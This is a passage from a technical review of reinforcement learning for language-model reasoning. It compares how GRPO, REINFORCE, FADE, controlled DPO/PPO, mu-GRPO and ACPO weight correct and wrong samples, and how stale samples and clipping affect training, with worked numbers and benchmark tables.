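Across seven maths benchmarks, the average score rose by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for the 4B model and 6.0 for the 8B model. These gains are surprisingly large for a method that doesn't use information about which answers are correct. They may not come from identifying flawed reasoning, because the method still performed competitively when Pei and colleagues replaced the misleading instruction with irrelevant Wikipedia articles.

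More likely, the training brings back habits the models already had. Pei and colleagues ran these tests with the thinking mode off, as Zhu and colleagues had. In the 4B model's answers to competition problems, words such as "Wait", which often introduce a correction, rose from 3.6 to 7.5 per answer.

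## How much weight good and bad samples should get during training

Every reinforcement learning method divides its weight between correct and wrong answers, and training only on wrong answers is one extreme. Most methods set this balance indirectly, through how they calculate the advantage, which is the signed weight on each sampled answer.

### Advantages as signed weights

The simplest advantage is an answer's reward minus the average reward of the answers sampled for the same problem. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If seven are correct, each of them gets +0.125 and the wrong one gets −0.875. Answers with the rarer outcome always get the weight with the larger magnitude. The eight weights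 always add up to zero, and if the answers are all correct or all wrong, every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two correct answers, each correct answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. With seven correct answers, the weights are +0.38 and −2.65.

Subtracting a baseline is meant to reduce noise without changing the average update, so with unlimited samples, the balance between correct and incorrect answers would affect only the size of the step on a given problem, not its direction. In practice, the balance matters because of few samples, reused batches and clipping, which are also why correct-only and incorrect-only training give different results.

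### Positive and negative gradient mass

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study led from Meta, compare methods by their gradient mass. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct and $q = 1-p$ is wrong, and the weights are $+w_S$ and $-w_F$, the masses are

$$m_S = w_S\,p, \qquad m_F = w_F\,q$$

The update is $m_S$ times the average gradient of the correct answers minus $m_F$ times the average gradient of the wrong ones. The table applies this to the group of eight, with the figure for correct answers first in each cell.

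| Method | Weights, 2 of 8 correct | Masses | Weights, 7 of 8 correct | Masses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, rewards 1 and 0 | +1, 0 | 0.25, 0 | +1, 0 | 0.88, 0 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | +1, −1 | 0.25, 0.75 | +1, −1 | 0.88, 0.13 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | +0.1, −1 | 0.03, 0.75 | +0.1, −1 | 0.09, 0.13 |
| Mean baseline | +0.75, −0.25 | 0.19, 0.19 | +0.13, −0.88 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| GRPO | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.43, 0.43 | +0.38, −2.65 | 0.33, 0.33 |
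| Mean baseline, failures doubled | +0.75, −0.50 | 0.19, 0.38 | +0.13, −1.75 | 0.11, 0.22 |
| Asymmetric power | +0.56, −0.06 | 0.14, 0.05 | +0.02, −0.77 | 0.01, 0.10 |

With a mean baseline, the total positive and negative weights are always equal in size. If seven of eight answers are correct, the incorrect one gets a weight of −0.875, which balances the combined weight of the other seven. Divided by the number of samples, each total has size $pq$, where $p$ is the fraction of correct answers and $q = 1 - p$. This is largest when the model solves a problem half the time. GRPO's equivalent is $\sqrt{pq}$, so it gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard problems.

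Plain REINFORCE has no baseline, so the balance between positive and negative weight depends on the reward given to wrong answers. A reward of 0 gives them no weight, while a reward of −1 gives them most of the mass on hard problems and little on easy ones. Decugis and colleagues state that rewards are 0 or 1 but list a negative mass of $q$ for REINFORCE, which fits rewards of +1 and −1.

The asymmetric power method gives a correct answer a weight of $q^2$ and a wrong answer a weight of $-p^2$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem and $q = 1 - p$. The model therefore learns mainly from correct answers to hard problems and wrong answers to easy ones.

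### When correct answers have too much mass

Decugis and colleagues kept the mean baseline and divided the weight on wrong answers by a constant $\delta$, so that only the balance between positive and negative weight changed. A $\delta$ of 0.5 doubles the total weight on wrong answers, and a $\delta$ above 1 shrinks it. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model and the 32B Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. At the start, the 7B model solved about 30% of its training problems and the 32B model about 50%.

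They report that excess positive mass makes entropy collapse faster. Their explanation is a formula for the change in entropy $H$ after one step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\,\big[(m_S - m_F)\,H - \text{Cov}(A, \log\pi)\big]$$

The covariance between an answer's advantage $A$ and its log-probability describes the usual loss of entropy when the model already gives high probability to the answers that earn high rewards. The other term is positive when $m_S$ exceeds $m_F$, so according to the formula, excess positive mass should raise entropy. This contradicts the text. The sign isn't a misprint in the main text, because the derivation in the appendix gives the same one.

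The term probably doesn't belong in the formula. If every sampled city in the four-city model gets a weight of +1, the positive mass is 1, the covariance is 0 and the entropy is 0.95, so the formula predicts that entropy rises by $0.95\eta$. But the average update is zero, because each city gains as much from being sampled as it loses when others are sampled, so to first order the entropy doesn't change. The derivation assumes that a product of two averaged gradients equals the average of $A\log\pi$, which is false for the part of $A$ that all samples share.

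The experimental result doesn't depend on the formula. In these runs, the entropy after a fixed number of steps closely followed the ratio $m_S\,p/(m_F\,q)$. At a solve rate of 0.3, this ratio is 0.43 for the mean baseline and 0.21 with failures doubled, and the run with the lower ratio kept more entropy. Limited sampling is a more likely cause than the extra term in the formula, and it can also explain why correct-only training loses diversity.

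However, high entropy does not necessarily mean that a model's outputs vary in useful ways. Decugis and colleagues found no correlation between a model's entropy and either its pass@100 or how fast it learned.

### When wrong answers have too much mass

Runs that gave extra weight to failures improved quickly at first, but later their reward and pass@100 fell and ordinary GRPO caught up. To find out why, Decugis and colleagues subtracted the model's parameters before reinforcement learning from those afterwards, focusing on the output layer's matrix.

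The matrix of logit changes across contexts can be split into separate directions, ordered by size. If one direction accounts for nearly all of the change, training changes the logits in almost the same proportions in every context, though the amount varies. After 500 steps, the leading direction accounted for 84% to 95% of the squared size of the change under all four methods measured. With equal positive and negative masses, this share later fell to about 62% in the 7B model. With extra negative mass, it stayed between 78% and 96%. The output layer accounted for about 90% of the change in the whole network with extra negative mass, compared with less than 10% with equal masses.

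The leading direction lowers the logits of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic text and identifiers that don't belong in code. This is useful for a model that has to write programs, but it's a crude change that the model can learn early.

Decugis and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the variety of failures. Correct programs resemble each other, while failures have many unrelated causes, so adding up the failures' gradients cancels what is specific to each and leaves only what they share. After removing the leading direction from the hidden embeddings, they found that the correlation between correct answers was 2.4 to 4.4 times as high as between wrong ones, which supports the claim that correct programs are more alike.

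Another of their checks supports the explanation less than they claim. The batch they examined had about six times as many tokens from failures as from successes. If the remainder were only noise, averaging over more tokens would make it about 0.40 times as large for failures as for successes. They measured a ratio of 0.73 to 0.79, so more of the signal specific to failures survived than noise alone would predict.

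An intervention gives stronger evidence that the two kinds of run learn differently. Resetting the last four layers towards their earlier values erased most of the gains of the run with failures doubled, but improved a balanced run. The effect is weaker in the larger 32B model, where the leading direction's share was 46% with extra negative mass and 2% with equal masses. Model size may not be the only reason, because the 32B run with extra negative mass used a $\delta$ of 0.8, a much smaller imbalance than the 0.3 and 0.5 used at 7B.

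### Changing the weights as training goes on

FADE, short for Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, adjusts both the balance and the emphasis on hard problems during the run. If $r$ is an answer's reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, the advantage is

$$A = (1-\bar r)^{\alpha-1}\,(r-\bar r) \quad\text{for correct answers, and the same divided by } \delta \text{ for wrong ones}$$

$$\alpha = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{3(1-\hat p)}{2\hat p},\,1,\,3\Big), \qquad \delta = \text{clip}\big(1+\hat H-H^*,\,0.3,\,1\big)$$

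Here $\hat p$ and $\hat H$ are running averages of the solve rate and the entropy, and $H^*$ is a target entropy. The clip function keeps a value between the two limits. A high $\alpha$ gives little weight to problems the model usually solves. $\alpha$ is at its maximum of 3 when the overall solve rate is 0.3, and it falls to 1.5 at 0.5 and 1 at 0.6. While the entropy is above its target, $\delta$ is 1 and the masses are equal. If the entropy falls 0.2 below the target, $\delta$ is 0.8 and wrong answers get 25% more weight.

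With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the group with two correct answers has weights of +0.65 and −0.27. In the group with seven correct answers, the weights are +0.04 and −0.39, so the single failure counts less than half as much as under the mean baseline.

The table gives results on the 454 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. The "power" method uses a fixed $\alpha$ of 2 and equal masses.

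| Weighting | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@100 | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| Mean baseline | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Failures doubled | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Power | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| Asymmetric power | 40.0 | 64.9 | 62.8 | 83.3 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

FADE scores highest in every column, but at pass@1 its lead over the best fixed weighting is within the reported error. Its lead at pass@100 is clearer, about two points. When Decugis and colleagues removed the adjustment of $\delta$, entropy collapsed, and when they removed the adjustment of $\alpha$, the model's answers became less diverse.

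The paper's claim about speed depends on the baseline. At 7B, FADE reached its peak after 30,000 steps and the power method after 50,000. The asymmetric power method needed only 20,000 steps and matched FADE's pass@1 of 56.1 on the previous version of the benchmark. At 32B, it also did better than FADE on competition maths, which was not part of the training. Its pass@1 was 70.3 on the 2024 AIME and 58.7 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 64.6 and 52.7 for FADE and 58.4 and 46.1 for the mean baseline. At 7B, FADE was ahead by 3.4 and 1.2 points. The asymmetric power method uses a fixed formula, but it shifts weight towards failures as the model solves more problems, so it does much of what a schedule would do.

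The maths results also raise doubts about whether narrow updates are harmful. A FADE run with a target entropy of 1.3 ended with 91% of its output-layer change in one direction, compared with 54% for a run with a target of 0.5. The 1.3 run, despite its narrower update, scored higher on both years of the AIME at pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Narrow updates may still limit very long runs, but they didn't prevent the model from doing well on an unfamiliar task.

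### Why negative-only training looked better elsewhere

When Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, pass@256 stayed at the base model's level, above GRPO's. Decugis and colleagues doubled the weight on wrong answers and got a lower pass@100 than with the mean baseline. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

One difference is the starting point. Zhu's 7B model already solved 63% of the MATH test problems on a single attempt, whereas the 7B model here solved about 30% of its training problems. Most of its samples were therefore failures, and when they lost probability, there was less often a good answer to gain it. The weights also differ. With a mean baseline, a problem that the model always fails gets no weight, however small $\delta$ is, while negative-only training lowers the probability of every answer to it.

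The length of training probably also matters. Both studies found rapid early gains from negative weight, but Zhu and colleagues warned that negative-only training makes the model worse after hundreds of steps. At 40,000 steps, Decugis and colleagues evaluated the run that gave failures double weight. Their batches were small, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but they followed the run well past its early gains.

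The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. Doubling the weight on failures lowered pass@100 on LiveCodeBench by two points, but the run still finished eight points above its starting model. On the 2024 AIME, doubling the weight gave a pass@1 of 43.1, compared with 37.9 for the mean baseline. Decugis and colleagues didn't test Weighted-REINFORCE or negative-only training, so there is no direct comparison in their setting.

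### Which half moves the model towards its final answers

The total weight on wrong answers doesn't show what those weights do to the model over a whole run. Wang and colleagues developed endpoint probing to measure this. They let training finish, collect the final model's answers to prompts it was not trained on, and call these answers endpoints. Then they go back to earlier checkpoints and ask whether each half of the update would have made the endpoints more likely. The score is

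$$s = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{end}}\mid x)\cdot u$$

where $u$ is the direction in which that half of the objective moves the parameters. A positive score means that a small step would move the model towards its eventual answer. The scores of the two halves add up to the score of the whole update.

After NPO, they applied this to DPO by training Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the chosen responses accounted for most of the movement towards the endpoints, and the rejected responses had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset of requests for help, the chosen responses moved the model towards the endpoints early in training, while the rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar change.

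The positive or negative half can help even when it moves the model away from its final answers. Removing the negative half early in training, or the positive half late, lowered the model's win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other when the other is leading. They also suggest that the late effect of the rejected responses helps DPO generalise to new kinds of prompt, which is plausible given the probe's results but was not tested.

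PPO and GRPO showed no such swap. At the checkpoints examined, the positive half moved the model towards the endpoints and the negative half moved it away. In PPO, the negative half was slightly stronger, so the whole update pointed very slightly away from the final answers. Wang and colleagues interpret this as exploration, because the negative updates keep the model from settling on its current answers. They acknowledge that the scores don't show whether the model finds better answers as a result.

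The PPO result is odd, since the model eventually reached those answers. The probe may miss part of the movement because it uses the plain gradient, while training used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step. The probe also leaves out any separate penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Wang and colleagues then changed the weights to suit each stage of training. Their controlled DPO multiplies DPO's positive weight by $2(1-\lambda)$ and its negative weight by $2\lambda$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1 between two chosen points in training. If DPO's weights are +0.05 and −0.05, the new weights start at +0.10 and 0, match DPO's when $\lambda = 0.5$, and end at 0 and −0.10.

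At its extremes, this schedule removes the same halves whose removal had lowered win rates. It might still help because it doubles the other half, or because a developer can set the two points so that neither half disappears completely during the run. Ending on negative weights alone also seems risky, since the rejected responses are often very unlikely by then, and pushing them down further shifts probability towards the model's most likely outputs. DPO's fading weights reduce this risk but don't remove it.

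For PPO and GRPO, the controlled versions multiply only the negative half by $\lambda$. One rule weakens it periodically and another keeps it at a fixed strength. A third, for GRPO, strengthens it as the model gets more problems right on every attempt, much as the asymmetric power method does. Across preference training, maths and tool use, the controlled methods scored higher than the originals, averaged over three runs each. However, the controlled methods have an extra setting to tune, and one value of that setting gives the original method, so some improvement is to be expected.

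### When the samples are out of date

Generating answers is slow, so developers usually take several training steps on each batch of samples. The model changes with each step, and the samples become stale. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{current probability of the token}}{\text{its probability when the model sampled it}}$$

With the usual clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2, a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio falls below 0.8, and a token with a positive advantage stops once its ratio exceeds 1.2.

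In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) tested how stale samples can get by taking 1,024 training steps per batch, compared with about four in standard GRPO. With the usual limits on the probability ratio, clipping removed more and more tokens from the updates, and a 7B maths model stopped improving early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. A lower limit of 0 never clips updates that reduce a token's probability, so hundreds of consecutive steps made the same wrong answers less likely. Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens with negative advantages dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed near 1.

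Tian and colleagues marked the tokens that training had pushed down furthest, defined as those with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. Ignoring the unmarked tokens that came after the first marked one prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the marked tokens did not.

For example, suppose the model sampled the wrong answer "It is Sydney, in the southeast." and training has since cut the probability of "Sydney" from 0.644 to 0.00006. The ratio for "Sydney" is about 0.0001, so training barely lowers its probability further. But the words "in the southeast" are still likely after "Sydney", so their ratios are near 1 and they get the full negative weight, even though the current model would almost never reach that context. An exact correction would multiply the weight on each later word by the ratio for everything before it, about 0.0001, but GRPO uses only the word's own ratio.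 Since all contexts share the same parameters, lowering the probability of these words after "Sydney" can damage answers that the model does give.

The remedy, μ-GRPO, keeps the loose limits but drops a failed answer entirely if any of its tokens falls below the threshold. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. M2PO is an earlier method that masks tokens whose ratios vary too much.

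| Model | GRPO, 4 steps per batch | GRPO, 1,024 steps | M2PO, 1,024 steps | μ-GRPO, 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 |

μ-GRPO recovers most or all of the accuracy that stale samples cost, and it needed less time than standard GRPO on every model. On Qwen3 8B, training took 25.9 hours instead of 58.2, though this is also the model on which it lost accuracy. The scores are for the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which flatters all the methods and could hide a late decline.

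Some new samples are still necessary. With the total number of steps fixed at 4,096, Qwen2.5-Math 7B scored 48.0 with four batches of samples and 45.7 with one. The mask also changes the balance between positive and negative mass, because it removes only failed answers. Part of its benefit could therefore come from less negative mass late in each batch.

### Clipping also changes the direction

Clipping affects unlikely tokens more than likely ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that, for small steps, the variance of a token's ratio is roughly proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability when the model sampled it. The variance is therefore about 81 times as large for a token with probability 0.1 as for one with probability 0.9. As samples get older, clipping removes mostly unlikely tokens, so likely ones come to dominate the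 update.

The number of steps per batch may explain why two opposite recommendations both worked in earlier studies. One study limited the influence of unlikely tokens and took two steps per batch. At that stage, unlikely tokens still dominate the updates and make them noisy. The other study trained only on tokens where the model was uncertain, which are often unlikely ones, and took 16 steps per batch. By then, clipping had removed the most extreme of these tokens.

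By removing tokens, clipping also changes the direction of the update. A clipped update on reused samples pointed about 47 degrees away from an update that used all the samples in a single step, although the two were similar in size.

The proposed remedy, adaptive clip policy optimisation (ACPO), sorts tokens into five groups by probability and gives each group its own clipping limits, $1 \pm (0.2 + 3\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratios in the group. The ratios of unlikely tokens can then change more before clipping removes those tokens from the update. DAPO uses one pair of limits for all tokens. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on six maths benchmarks.

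| Method | 2 steps per batch | 16 steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| ACPO | 39.9 | 38.7 |

ACPO helps more when the samples are older, as the analysis predicts, but a lag of 16 steps is far shorter than 1,024. If $\sigma$ exceeds 0.27, the lower limit falls below zero and clipping never stops a negative push. That setting led to collapse in Tian and colleagues' experiments, so ACPO might also need a mask on very stale samples.

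A gate would reduce the push gradually instead of cutting it off at a limit. Mouiche and Bahi's gate does this for unlikely rejected responses in DPO, but they tested it on fixed preference pairs, not on stale samples in reinforcement learning. The ratio $\rho$ already acts as a gate on each token, since it shrinks the push as the token becomes less likely. The collapse under loose limits shows that such a gate must also depend on the preceding text.

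The same paper found that the gradient from answers with negative advantages aligned substantially better with the total update than that from answers with positive advantages. Its interpretation is that reinforcement learning on reasoning depends more on correcting errors than on reinforcing success, so a rule that removes mainly negative updates could move the model in a different direction.

The total update includes the negative half, so the alignment shows which half dominates a step but not whether wrong answers improve the model more than right ones do. In Wang's PPO runs, the negative half slightly outweighed the positive one while moving the model away from its final answers. The failures in the programming experiments also shared one strong direction, which could dominate the total update even if it taught the model little beyond which tokens don't belong in code.
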